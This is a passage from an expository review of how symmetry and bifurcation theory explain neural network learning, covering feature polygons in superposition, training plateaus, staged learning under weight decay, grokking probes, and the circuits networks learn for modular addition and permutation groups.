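These polygons fit equivariant bifurcation theory, but no one seems to have published a derivation of them from it. *Nonlinear Dynamics In Optimization Landscape of Shallow Neural Networks* claims to be the first application of equivariant degree to the loss landscapes of neural networks, but it treats the student–teacher problem, as Arjevani and Field do. *The Persian Rug* (2024) uses symmetry to solve a version of the toy model, but for very large numbers of features, where the individual overlaps matter only through their statistics.

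A derivation could start from the state W = 0 with every bias equal to 1/(2c). This network ignores its input and outputs the average value of each feature, and it keeps the full symmetry O(2) × S_c. Weight decay can serve as the control parameter, so add γ(‖W₁‖² + … + ‖W_c‖²) to H. Close to this state all outputs are positive and the ReLU has no effect. To second order in the weights, H then changes by

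(γ − 2)(‖W₁‖² + … + ‖W_c‖²) + (3/(2c))‖W₁ + … + W_c‖².

The state is a minimum for γ > 2. At γ = 2 it loses stability in the 2(c − 1) directions in which the columns sum to zero. These directions form an irreducible representation, and rotating the plane by 180 degrees reverses all of them, so the reduced equations have no quadratic terms. Within this space, the isotropy subgroup of a regular c-sided polygon fixes a single line, so the equivariant branching lemma guarantees a branch of regular polygons. Just below γ = 2, their corners are about √((2 − γ)/c) from the origin, so the bifurcation is a pitchfork.

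For five features, solving the two equations for l and b at smaller and smaller γ gives an unbroken path from the uniform state to the pentagon of Chen and colleagues. The lemma also guarantees a branch of squares in which the fifth feature stays at zero. The losses in the table are values of H and include weight decay.

| γ | Length in the pentagon | Bias in the pentagon | Loss of the pentagon | Loss of the square |
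|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 3.72 | 3.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | −0.01 | 2.64 | 2.54 |
| 0.25 | 0.97 | −0.10 | 1.66 | 1.77 |
| 0 | 1.17 | −0.28 | 0.24 | 0.85 |

Symmetry and one eigenvalue thus imply that the pentagon exists, but they do not determine whether the features form a pentagon or a square. Just below γ = 2 the network is effectively linear. If the columns add up to zero, H depends on W only through the frame operator, and all tight frames of the right size have the same loss. For five features, these frames form a four-dimensional family, even after removing rotations. A generic loss with this symmetry would already differ between them at fourth order.

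As γ decreases, the ReLU breaks the tie by clipping negative outputs, which reduces the loss. It first clips an output of the square at γ = 1.6 and an output of the pentagon at γ ≈ 1.38, so the square has the lower loss at first. The reduction grows faster than linearly with the overlap, so making some overlaps more negative and others less so reduces the loss further. The pentagon is therefore a saddle just below γ ≈ 1.38. Its loss falls below the square's only at γ ≈ 0.35, and it is a minimum at γ = 0. It must become stable somewhere between γ ≈ 1.38 and γ = 0, as the student–teacher minimum did at k ≈ 5.58. Finding where would require the Hessian along the branch in the directions that distort the pentagon.

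### Unequal and correlated features

All of this assumes identical features. Elhage and colleagues tested what happens when one feature differs, starting with five features in two dimensions, each active 5 percent of the time. When they made one feature more frequent, the other four directions moved away from it. When they made it rarer, the others moved closer, and below some frequency the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs, with the rare feature at zero. They confirmed that the losses of the two arrangements cross at that frequency.

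This is forced symmetry breaking. A pentagon with one unusual corner keeps only the reflection through that corner, so its fixed-point subspace has eight dimensions instead of two, and the equations become harder to solve. Small differences don't change the list of shapes, because non-degenerate minima persist, but lengths and angles vary continuously with the data.

Larger differences between features determine which ones the network encodes at all. When Guo and colleagues let the frequencies of features fall off as a power law, the more frequent features were more likely to be encoded and had longer columns. The width needed to encode every feature increased, although the loss fell. With identical features, the network could omit any subset of a given size, whereas here the data largely determine which ones it omits.

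Correlations between features change the list of configurations. Suppose six features come in three pairs and the two members of a pair are always active together. Only 48 of the 720 permutations of the features are then still symmetries. The hexagon, previously one configuration, becomes five, because there are five ways to place the pairs on its corners that these symmetries, combined with rotations or reflections of the plane, cannot turn into one another. These five can have different losses. In the experiments of Elhage and colleagues, the members of a pair ended up side by side. As the features became less sparse, each pair gradually merged into a single direction that encoded the sum of its two features. The networks tended to place anticorrelated features, which are never active together, opposite each other.

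With other correlations, the features may not form a regular polytope. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites work from 2026 in which correlated data produced clusters and cycles of features. Symmetry can still help predict their arrangement if the correlations are themselves symmetric, but this requires knowing the correlations before training.

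## Does training pass through symmetry-breaking stages in a predictable order?

Most of the results so far concern which configurations can exist, while this section covers the order in which training approaches them. The two-weight network in the first section left a single saddle, but a larger network can pass close to several in turn, and its loss then falls in stages. Theory predicts the order and timing of these stages in some cases, but the predictions depend on the data and the starting weights as well as the symmetry group.

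### Hidden units that learn to differ

The classic example is Saad and Solla's 1995 paper *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, which studies a student network with K hidden units that learns from a teacher of the same size. All outgoing weights equal 1, and the activation function is the S-shaped error function erf(x/√2). The teacher's weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. The N inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the student trains on each example only once.

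When N is large, it is enough to track the inner products between weight vectors, called overlaps, rather than the individual weights. The average error depends only on the overlaps, which obey a closed set of differential equations. Time in these equations, α, is the number of examples divided by N.

With K = 3 and a learning rate of η = 0.1, the student quickly reaches a state in which each of its units has the same overlap, about 0.26, with each teacher unit. The small-η equations give an error of 0.0203 there, compared with 0.5 for a student that always outputs zero. The error then stays on a plateau, because this state is close to a saddle. If a student unit's overlap with one teacher unit grows slightly while its other overlaps shrink, the error does not change to first order, but the difference grows exponentially. It increases by a factor of e in a time τ/η, where

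τ = (π/2K)(2K − 1)^(1/2)(2K + 1)^(3/2).

A difference that starts at size ε therefore takes about (τ/η) ln(1/ε) time to become large. For K = 3, τ is 21.7, which gives these estimates.

| Initial difference ε | Length of the plateau in α | Examples needed if N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 6,000 | 60 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3,000 | 30 million |
| 10⁻² | 1,000 | 10 million |

Saad and Solla chose initial overlaps below 10⁻¹² for their plots. Random vectors have overlaps of about 1/√N, or 0.01 for N = 10,000, so an ordinary random start leads to a much shorter plateau.

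The plateau corresponds to the point with equal weights in the second section, with teacher units in place of inputs. The specialisation block there has (K − 1)² directions, four in this example, and symmetry forces them to grow at the same rate. The student units therefore specialise at the same time, each towards a different teacher unit. The initial differences decide which student unit copies which teacher unit, but the outcomes are all equivalent by symmetry. Specialisation happens in a single stage, so there is no order to predict. If the teacher units had different lengths, symmetry would no longer force equal growth rates, and the student units could specialise one after another.

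The length of the plateau also depends on the architecture and the optimiser. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning for Soft Committee Machines* (2021) reports that when the student has more units than the teacher, the plateau lengthens in proportion to the student's width, but its height stays the same. In *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, Inoue, Park and Okada found that ordinary gradient descent takes longer to leave the plateau when the teacher's weight vectors are more correlated. They found no plateau at low learning rates with natural gradient descent, which rescales each step according to how strongly the weights affect the network's output, so a symmetric saddle does not guarantee a long delay.

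The method is most useful for networks with few hidden units. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) notes that the table of overlaps becomes a large matrix when the width grows with the number of inputs.

### One direction at a time in linear networks

Linear networks can have several stages, and their equations have an exact solution, which Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli published in 2014. Take a network with one hidden layer and inputs that are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The singular value decomposition splits the target matrix into independent input–output directions with strengths s₁ > s₂ > …. If the initial weights line up with these directions and both layers start at equal size, each direction behaves like a separate copy of the two-weight network. Without weight decay, its learned strength p obeys

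dp/dt = 2p(s − p).

This is logistic growth. Starting from a small p₀, the direction reaches half its final strength s at time ln(s/p₀ − 1)/(2s). For three directions with final strengths 4, 2 and 1, the times are as follows.

| Strength s | Half learned, p₀ = 10⁻² | Half learned, p₀ = 10⁻⁶ | Half learned, p₀ = 10⁻¹² | Time from 10 to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.90 | 3.63 | 0.55 |
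| 2 | 1.32 | 3.63 | 7.08 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 2.30 | 6.91 | 13.8 | 2.20 |

The network learns the strongest direction first. A smaller initial value p₀ delays each direction's rise without slowing it, so the stages move further apart. At p₀ = 10⁻², the stages overlap and the loss shows no clear plateaus.

Each stage of learning reduces the symmetry of the weights. With ten hidden units, the symmetry group contains O(10), the rotations and reflections of the hidden layer. At the origin, all of these leave the weights unchanged. Once the network has learned one direction, it uses one dimension of the hidden layer, and only O(9), acting on the other nine, still leaves the weights unchanged. The next two stages reduce this isotropy subgroup to O(8) and then O(7). The sequence of subgroups is the same whichever direction the network learns first. The data's singular values determine the order in which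 it learns the directions.

The order also depends on the starting weights. Suppose a direction of strength 1 starts at p₀ = 0.001 and one of strength 0.8 starts at 0.01. The weaker direction is half learned at time 2.7 and the stronger one at 3.5. If both starting values are a million times smaller, the stronger direction is half learned first, at 10.4 compared with 11.4 for the weaker one. In a network with one hidden layer, sufficiently small initial weights restore the expected order.

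Deeper networks do not always learn directions in order of decreasing strength. With two hidden layers and equal weights u in all three layers, the equation for a direction of strength s is du/dt = u²(s − u³). The Hessian at the origin is zero, so growth is not exponential at first, and the delay from a starting weight u₀ is about 1/(su₀) instead of a multiple of ln(1/u₀). If a direction of strength 0.8 starts with weights twice as large as those of a direction of strength 1, the network learns the weaker direction first, and shrinking both starting weights by the same factor does not change the order. In this simplified model, learning in order of decreasing strength requires starting weights that are similar in size as well as small.

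### From saddle to saddle

Arthur Jacot and colleagues proposed in 2021 that deep linear networks with very small initial weights visit a sequence of saddles at which the network computes linear maps of increasing rank. They proved this for the path from the origin to the next saddle and supported the rest with simulations. In 2025, Yedi Zhang, Saxe and Peter Latham extended the idea to ReLU, convolutional and attention-based networks. Near each saddle, a wide network computes a function that a narrower one could also compute, and escaping the saddle adds an effective hidden unit, filter or attention head. The invariant subspaces from the first section are relevant here because a network whose units are equal or zero behaves like a smaller network.

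In the same year, Daniel Kunin and colleagues turned this picture into a procedure called alternating gradient flows. Almost all units begin dormant, with tiny weights. During a plateau, each dormant unit turns towards a direction that would help reduce the remaining error, and a utility function measures how much it would help. One unit then grows quickly, the active units adjust together until they minimise the loss, and the cycle repeats with the new error. The procedure predicts the order and timing of the drops in loss for several small architectures, including the order in which networks learn Fourier features in modular addition.

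Because the utility depends on the remaining error, what a network has already learned can change what it learns next. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Quadratic Forms*, derive an equation that makes this explicit. They consider any layer built from interchangeable units and expand its output f around zero weights. If wᵢ lists all the weights of unit i, then to second order

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ wᵢᵀA(x)wᵢ,

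where f₀ is the output at zero weights and the matrix A(x) depends on the architecture and the input. The derivation requires the output to be three times differentiable and, in its simplest form, each unit's gradient to vanish when that unit's weights are zero. For gradient flow on the squared error, if the matrices A(x) for all training examples have the same eigenvectors, the total squared weight zₖ along eigenvector k obeys

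dzₖ/dt = zₖ(rₖ − Σⱼ Cₖⱼzⱼ).

Here rₖ measures how strongly feature k correlates with the target, and Cₖⱼ measures how much features k and j overlap. Ecologists use the same equation for competing species. If the features don't overlap, feature k appears after a time of about (1/rₖ) ln(1/ε), where ε is the initial size, so features with larger rₖ appear first.

This rule can fail when features overlap. Let r₁ = 1, r₂ = 0.9 and r₃ = 0.5, set each Cₖₖ to 1, and let only features 1 and 2 overlap, with C₁₂ = 0.95. Feature 1 grows first and reaches z₁ = 1. The growth rate of feature 2 then becomes 0.9 − 0.95 = −0.05, so feature 2 shrinks and feature 3 appears next. Ranking features by initial growth rate predicts that feature 2 appears second, but the network does not learn it.

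Ziyin and colleagues compared the expansion with small perceptrons, convolutional layers and attention heads. The targets had four components with strengths 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. When the initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.01, the quadratic form closely matched the growth of each component under gradient descent, momentum and Adam. At 0.2, the approximation visibly departed from the real training curves. The targets were themselves quadratic forms, which favours the approximation.

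The theory also covers less than its generality suggests. For a two-layer tanh network, the quadratic form is linear in the input, so it describes only how the network learns the linear part of its task. In attention with trainable value and output matrices, the queries and keys do not appear at this order, and each head averages its inputs. The expansion also cannot explain Saad and Solla's plateau. Their student network has fixed outgoing weights, and near zero it computes a multiple of (w₁ + … + w_K)·x, which depends only on the sum of the weight vectors. Differences between the units first affect the output at third order. Ziyin and colleagues attribute plateaus that their theory does not explain to such higher-order terms.

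When a task has very many features whose strengths decrease as a power law, the separate drops in loss merge into a smooth power law in training time. In the paper's experiments, the predicted exponent held in a network whose features had this property by design, but an ordinary tanh network trained on the raw input did not follow the power law. A smooth loss curve can therefore be made up of many sudden stages, but it is not evidence that they exist.

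### Exact symmetry and approximate symmetry

As the first section showed, gradient descent never separates hidden units with identical weights, so the isotropy subgroup can grow but cannot shrink. This seems to contradict the claim that networks lose their symmetry in stages.

The conflict disappears because the saddles near the training trajectory have exact symmetry, while the trajectory itself has none to lose. After a random start, no two units are exactly equal, so the isotropy subgroup under relabelling contains only the identity. A network on Saad and Solla's plateau is close to a point where all units are equal, and later it is far from any such point. The stages are changes in approximate symmetry, which depends on how large a difference between units one chooses to ignore.

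Yang, Poggio and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning*, give limits on how fast this can happen. Let d be the distance between the weights of two units before a gradient-descent step with learning rate η, and d′ the distance after it. If ℓ is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, then

(1 − ηℓ)d ≤ d′ ≤ (1 + ηℓ)d.

The upper limit allows slightly different units to separate exponentially. With ηℓ = 0.01, two units that start 10⁻¹² apart need at least 2,777 steps to reach a distance of 1. The limit holds for any architecture with interchangeable units and any task whose loss has bounded curvature, provided every unit follows the same update rule. Dropout violates this condition because it switches off units individually, so it can separate identical units.

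The lower limit concerns the opposite process, in which distinct units merge and exact symmetry increases. Two distinct units cannot become exactly equal in a finite number of steps when the learning rate is below η* = 1/ℓ, but they can when it is above η*. For example, along a single quadratic direction with curvature c, each step multiplies the difference between the units by 1 − ηc, so they merge in one step if η = 1/c and never merge exactly at any other learning rate. Crossing the threshold therefore makes merging possible but not inevitable. Units can still become nearly equal at lower learning rates. With ηc = 0.5, the difference halves at every step and falls by a factor of about 10¹² in 40 steps.

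Real training may often exceed the threshold, because gradient descent tends to increase the largest curvature until it is near 2/η. In this regime, called the edge of stability, ηℓ is about 2. Yang and colleagues suggest that networks first learn the task with distinct units and later simplify as units merge.

One experiment tested the learning-rate threshold on a two-layer network trained to classify handwritten digits, whose units' initial weights lay on the surface of a sphere. A small learning rate preserved the number of connected pieces, loops and cavities in this cloud of units, while a large one changed it. The network learned the task in both cases. However, a finite set of points has loops and cavities only at a chosen scale, so the result depends on that scale and does not show that individual units became exactly equal.

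### Changing weight decay instead of training time

Training a new network at each of many values of weight decay γ gives a different kind of sequence, because the landscape changes with γ. In a linear network with one hidden layer, each direction has a threshold equal to its strength, so the directions with strengths 4, 2 and 1 appear at γ = 4, 2 and 1 as γ decreases slowly from a high value. Ladewig and colleagues describe similar cascades, made up of jumps, in deeper linear networks.

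With one hidden layer, directions appear in the same order as weight decay γ is lowered as the network learns them in training, because both orders depend on the eigenvalues of the Hessian at the origin, γ − s, where s is a direction's strength. The sign of each eigenvalue determines whether a nonzero solution exists, and its size determines how quickly a trajectory leaves the origin. The two orders can differ if weight decay penalizes some directions more than others. For example, if it is three times as strong for the direction of strength 4 as for the direction of strength 2, the stronger direction appears at γ = 1.33, after the weaker one has appeared at γ = 2. Without weight decay, the network still learns the stronger direction first.

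*Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks* (Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner, 2026) examines how each transition relates to the task by building up a task one feature at a time. A partial task fixes some features and leaves the others free, and the paper calls transformations that change only the free features contingent symmetries. Each new independent requirement removes one such freedom and adds one direction of weight change with positive Fisher information, so moving the weights that way measurably changes how well the network represents the specified features. This is forced symmetry breaking, because every new requirement changes the loss. Ersoy and colleagues stress that they add features in order for the purpose of analysis, and that an optimiser need not follow the same order.

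Their distinction between curvature and information also clarifies the two-weight network. At s = 1 and γ = 0.2, the Hessian at each minimum has eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4. The eigenvalue 1.6 corresponds to changing the product uv, so it carries information about the task. The eigenvalue 0.4 corresponds to increasing one weight while decreasing the other, which leaves uv unchanged to first order. Weight decay alone creates this second curvature, so a positive Hessian eigenvalue does not show that the network has learned something.

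Noise in the data is another control parameter because a direction becomes detectable only when its strength exceeds a threshold that depends on the noise. Ersoy and colleagues find that features have the same ranking under noise as under uniform weight decay, but the rankings can differ when the penalties are unequal. They derive these results for linear networks. They also summarise earlier experiments in which nonlinear networks passed through several transitions, each associated with a distinct aspect of the task, as weight decay changed. No one has identified the symmetry group behind those transitions, so they are evidence for stages but only weak evidence for symmetry breaking.

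The size of the training set can also be a control parameter. Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr (1998), in *Phase transitions in soft–committee machines*, analysed networks like those of Saad and Solla in statistical equilibrium, trained with strong noise. As the training set grows, the hidden units change from unspecialised to specialised. The change is continuous with two hidden units and discontinuous with more. The quadratic terms of the specialisation block, discussed in the second section, gave the same division between two units and more. This difference follows from the symmetry group, unlike the order of the modes in a linear network.

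### Symmetry breaking and restoration as a general principle

In *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) suggest, much more broadly, that learning consists mainly of jumps between states with different symmetry. Fitting the data breaks symmetries and makes the network more complex, while weight decay and the noise of stochastic gradient descent restore symmetries and simplify it.

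The role of weight decay follows from a short calculation. For two hidden units with weights w₁ and w₂,

‖w₁‖² + ‖w₂‖² = ½‖w₁ + w₂‖² + ½‖w₁ − w₂‖².

The penalty therefore includes the squared difference between the units. If the loss has curvature −0.3 in a direction that separates two equal units, a weight decay of γ = 0.5 raises the curvature to 0.2 and makes equal weights stable in that direction. The effect of gradient noise is less certain. Ziyin and colleagues argue that the noise is weaker at symmetric states, so weights tend to drift towards them, but they acknowledge that this argument is informal.

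One study measured the squared distance between the weights and the nearest symmetric state during training, and counted the symmetry as broken when this exceeded a threshold between 0.05 and 0.2. In a student–teacher network whose units started an average distance of about 10⁻⁴ apart, the breaking times coincided well with rapid drops in the loss. This agrees with the proposal that training passes through symmetry-breaking stages, but it is a weak test. When all weights start near zero, any learning that makes them grow by different amounts also increases the distances between them. The distances would therefore cross a fixed threshold at about the same time as the loss fell even if symmetry had no special role.

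Removing the symmetry gives a more informative test. Image classifiers often show neural collapse, in which differences between images of the same class disappear from the later layers. Ziyin and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-18, a common image network, with a version that had no permutation symmetry. The standard network showed neural collapse, while the modified one kept substantial variation within classes. Removing the symmetry also changes the optimisation problem in other ways, so the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of symmetry. Ziyin and colleagues list the main objections to their proposal: symmetry may need help from regularisation or noise, some of the same phenomena may occur without it, and a deeper property such as topology may explain both.

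### A bifurcation in a probe

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, aims to detect the moment when structure emerges in a network without using any labels. The method attaches a probe, a small statistical model that describes the hidden activations but has no influence on the network. The probe represents the activations as a mixture of K round clusters that share one precision β, the inverse of a cluster's variance. If all cluster centres start at the mean activation, the Hessian of the probe's loss in the directions that separate them has the eigenvalues

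(β/K)(1 − βσᵢ²),

where σᵢ² is the variance of the activations along their i-th principal direction. Each eigenvalue occurs K − 1 times. The common centre therefore loses stability when β exceeds β_c = 1/σ₁², where σ₁² is the largest variance. Kenneth Rose and colleagues derived the equivalent threshold for fixed data in 1990. Yang lets both β and β_c change during training and uses their ratio to track its progress.

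| Setting | When β passed β_c | What happened in the network |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on small images in ten classes, trained without labels | Already above it before training | Clusters developed during training |
| Addition modulo 97, weight decay 1 | Step 37 | Generalised at about step 8,900 |
| Addition modulo 97, weight decay 0.3 | Step 36 | Generalised at about step 38,000 |
| Addition modulo 97, no weight decay | Step 36 | Did not generalise within 50,000 steps |
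| Activations of the language model Pythia-160M | Above it from the start | No crossing to compare |

The addition experiments study grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples long before it generalises to new ones. Yang interprets the crossing as the point at which the network becomes able to generalise, and the long wait as a slow escape from a saddle. But the crossing happens at almost the same step in networks that generalise early, late or not at all during the run, and the network without weight decay reached a higher ratio than any that generalised. Weight decay predicts the delay much better. Across six levels of weight decay, the delay was roughly proportional to its −1.23 power, an empirical fit that Yang does not derive from the bifurcation. The runs without weight decay are too short to show that those networks never generalise, since networks with a weight decay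 of 0.1 needed about 147,000 steps to do so.

The early crossing has a simpler explanation. While all the centres stay at the mean, the best-fitting precision β is 1 divided by the activations' average variance per direction. The threshold β_c is 1 divided by their largest variance in any direction, so the best-fitting ratio β/β_c is the largest variance divided by the average. This is above 1 unless the variance is the same in every direction. A probe that starts with a low β and learns to fit its data will therefore normally cross the threshold, even on the activations of a frozen, untrained network.

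The timing also depends on arbitrary scales. Yang starts the probe at β = e^(−2.5), or 0.082, which is below β_c only if the largest variance is less than 12.2. Rescaling a network's ReLU units changes β_c and can remove the crossing without changing the function the network computes.

Even in the probe, the bifurcation need not be the pitchfork that Yang describes. The theory for n interchangeable units applies to the probe's centres. Expanding the probe's loss to third order gives a cubic term proportional to the skewness of the activations along the principal direction. With three or more centres (Yang's probes had ten) and skewed activations, this term is nonzero and no small stable branch exists near the threshold, so the centres should jump. β_c is still correct, but the gradual growth assumed beyond it is not guaranteed.

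The experiments on sparse autoencoders are more informative. A sparse autoencoder represents the activations of another network as a combination of a few directions, called atoms, from a large dictionary. Yang trained one with 2,048 atoms on a frozen layer of Pythia-160M for 20,000 steps and measured each atom's purity, the share of its 100 most strongly activating words that belong to the same part of speech. Early in training, an atom's purity was almost unrelated to its final purity. The rank correlation was 0.03 at step 46, 0.16 at step 261, where Yang places the onset of the transition, and 0.41 at step 1,000.

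The purest tenth of atoms at step 1,000 ended with an average purity of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the least pure tenth and 0.22 for random words. Similar correlations appeared in dictionaries of 256 to 8,192 atoms, and word frequency did not explain them. Early purity is therefore a useful predictor, but a correlation of 0.41 accounts for only about 17 percent of the variation in final ranks. Most of the outcome is not yet determined at step 1,000, contrary to the paper's statement that a feature's interpretability "is determined very early on". Any gradual learning process in which atoms keep part of their early direction would also produce a positive correlation, even without a bifurcation.

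A bifurcation in the network itself would require a critical point of the network's loss at which an eigenvalue of the Hessian crosses zero as a control parameter varies. Linear networks under changing weight decay meet this standard. Yang's probe has a separate loss and Hessian, so it can bifurcate while the network's loss landscape stays the same.

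## Which features does a network learn when the task itself is a group?

Modular addition, the task in the last section's grokking experiments, is one of the few learning problems whose symmetry is exact and known before training. Researchers have also worked out in detail what small networks learn from it, so we can check which parts of the result can be predicted from symmetry.

Take two numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime. The correct answer is the remainder of a + b after division by p. A network with one hidden layer gives every candidate answer c a score,

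score(c) = Σ w(c)·σ(u(a) + v(b)),

where the sum runs over the hidden units. Each unit has a separate weight u(a) for every value of a, and likewise v(b) and w(c). Nothing in this format indicates that 3 and 4 are neighbours, or even that they are numbers.

### Shifts and frequencies

If the training set contains all p² sums, the loss has a data symmetry. Shifting a by s and b by t shifts the answer by s + t, so shifting u, v and w by s, t and s + t respectively leaves the loss unchanged. The isotypic decomposition under these shifts splits the functions of a into the constants and (p − 1)/2 planes. Plane k consists of the waves of frequency k, the combinations of cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p). A shift by s rotates this plane by the angle 2πks/p. As with the plane waves of pattern formation, a linear map that commutes with all shifts cannot mix frequencies.

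Waves are also useful for computing the sum, because cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) reaches its maximum of 1 only at the correct c. For p = 5 there are two frequencies. If a = 3 and b = 4, the correct c is 2, and the cosines give each c these scores.

| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
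| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

With either frequency alone, the correct answer scores 0.69 higher than the next candidate. With both, the lead is 2.5. A single frequency gives a much narrower lead for a larger prime, only 0.0015 when p = 113. Using frequencies 1 and 15 together increases that lead to 0.17, because candidates that score almost as high as the correct answer on one frequency score much lower on the other.

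A layer of units with σ(x) = x² can produce these cosines. Let a unit have the weights

u(a) = cos(α + 2πka/p), v(b) = cos(β + 2πkb/p), w(c) = cos(α + β + 2πkc/p).

The square of u(a) + v(b) contains the product 2u(a)v(b), and multiplying this by w(c) gives ½cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) plus terms that depend on the phases α and β. If the phases vary suitably across units, the phase-dependent terms cancel when the units are summed, leaving the terms in a + b − c.

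Multiplying every number by a non-zero r also preserves addition, because r(a + b) = ra + rb. It turns frequency k into frequency rk. For p = 5, doubling sends 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 to 0, 2, 4, 1, 3 and exchanges the two frequencies. For any prime, some r turns any given frequency into any other. A network that uses one frequency therefore has equally good copies that use each of the others, and symmetry cannot determine which frequency training selects.

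Sets of frequencies can still differ in quality. For p = 113, frequencies 1 and 2 together give a lead of only 0.008, and no multiplication turns them into 1 and 15. There are 1,540 possible pairs of frequencies, or 28 if pairs that differ only by relabelling are counted once.

Waves can solve the task, but that does not show that training must find them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) raises this objection to an earlier analysis that decomposes the weights into frequencies from the start. The paper tries to use the statistics of the training data to derive which frequencies are selected, for a table in which some labels are wrong. For a complete and correct table, the shifts already justify the choice of basis. But any function is a sum of waves, so a unit could contain all frequencies at once, and the decomposition does not explain why a trained unit would contain only one.

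### Permutations and the coset dispute

The same approach works for groups in which the order of multiplication matters, such as S₅, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects. An irreducible group representation ρ assigns a matrix ρ(g) to every element g so that ρ(g)ρ(h) = ρ(gh). In modular addition, these matrices are the rotations by multiples of 2πk/p. S₅ has seven irreducible group representations, with dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The functions on the group split into seven blocks whose dimensions are the squares of these numbers, and 1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 120.

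Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that networks multiply such matrices. In their account, the network turns a and b into ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is largest at c = ab. For modular addition this trace is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), so the account includes the cosine method that Neel Nanda and colleagues had found in a network trained on addition modulo 113.

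Chughtai and colleagues studied a network of 128 ReLU units trained on S₅. They found that 119 units used the standard four-dimensional representation of the group, and seven used the one-dimensional sign representation, which distinguishes even from odd permutations. The other two units were always off. The traces for these two representations explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the scores, and removing the unexplained part of the scores lowered the test loss by 70 percent.

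Chughtai and colleagues then trained 50 networks from different random seeds. Most used the sign and standard representations of the group, but the networks differed in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. None used the six-dimensional representation. They concluded that networks draw on a common family of features, but that researchers cannot infer one network's features from another's.

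Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that the input to a typical unit took only a few values, one for each coset of some subgroup. Multiplying every element of a subgroup by the same element gives a coset. For example, the permutations that send object 1 to position 5 are a coset of the 24 permutations that keep object 1 in place.

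A unit of this kind assigns the first permutation a value of 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which of five cosets contains it, and does the same for the second permutation using cosets of a related subgroup. The two values cancel if and only if the product sends 1 to 5, so when the unit is active, the network can rule out every permutation that sends 1 to 5. Twenty-five pairs of object and position are enough to identify any permutation.

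Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the sign representation, where it is just multiplication by 1 or −1. They argued that a function constant on cosets often has most of its weight in a few blocks, so Chughtai and colleagues' evidence was also consistent with a network that uses cosets. To test their account, they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which should make each unit a cleaner test of coset membership. The average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

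In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) showed how the two observations are related. The standard group representation ρ of S₅ permutes five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The weight a typical unit gives to an input x is the inner product of one of these vectors, b, with ρ(x)a, where a is a fixed vector. This weight lies in a single block, and it is constant on cosets of the isotropy subgroup of b because it depends on x only through the vector to which x⁻¹ moves b. Wu and colleagues proved that a weight function has both properties exactly when it has this form.

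The set of permuted vectors also helps explain which features networks learn. Multiplying the standard group representation by the sign gives another four-dimensional representation, but networks learn it less often. Its smallest set of permuted vectors has ten members, the original five and their negatives. The circuit that Wu and colleagues describe needs a unit for every ordered pair of vectors, so it needs at least 25 units for the standard representation and 100 for the other. Across the group representations of S₅, how often networks learned each one tracked the size of its smallest set, not its dimension. This explanation came after the observation, but it uses isotropy subgroups to distinguish two features that look equally simple in the isotypic decomposition.

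Wu and colleagues tested how complete each account was by using it to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy without trying every input. Their own account gave a bound of at least 95 percent for 45 of 100 networks. It gave no useful bound for most of the others, and they say they understand only about half the networks. The coset account gave a bound of zero for all 100, but this is weak evidence against it, because an unnecessarily crude proof can also give zero. The interventions of Stander and colleagues are also weak evidence for the coset account, because Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that could not be using the coset method and got results in the same direction.

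The dispute shows the risk of matching circuits to group theory. S₅ has seven irreducible representations and 156 subgroups, so an investigator who looks for algebraic structure in the weights has many chances to find it. Both teams described individual units correctly, and all the networks that Wu and colleagues examined had both properties. But neither team explained how the units combine to give the right answer.

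### The largest margin

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, proved that single-frequency units are optimal for maximizing a network's margin at a fixed total weight size. The margin is the smallest lead, over all inputs, of the correct score over the best wrong one. Weight size is fixed because larger weights automatically increase the margin, and it is measured by the sum of the cubed lengths of the units' weight vectors. Earlier theory shows that when training penalizes weight size, the global minimum of the loss approaches the largest possible margin for that weight size as the penalty becomes very weak.

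The theorem covers squared activations, the complete addition table and at least 4(p − 1) units. Every network with the largest margin then has a single frequency in each active unit and phases that add up as in the formulas above. Every frequency also appears in at least one unit. The margin is

√(2/27) / (√p·(p − 1)).

For p = 5 the maximum margin is 0.0304, and 16 units are enough to reach it. The best network that uses only one of the two frequencies has a margin of 0.0168. The difference comes from the table of cosines. With the same total weight, using one frequency gives a lead proportional to 0.69, while splitting the weight equally between both gives 1.25.

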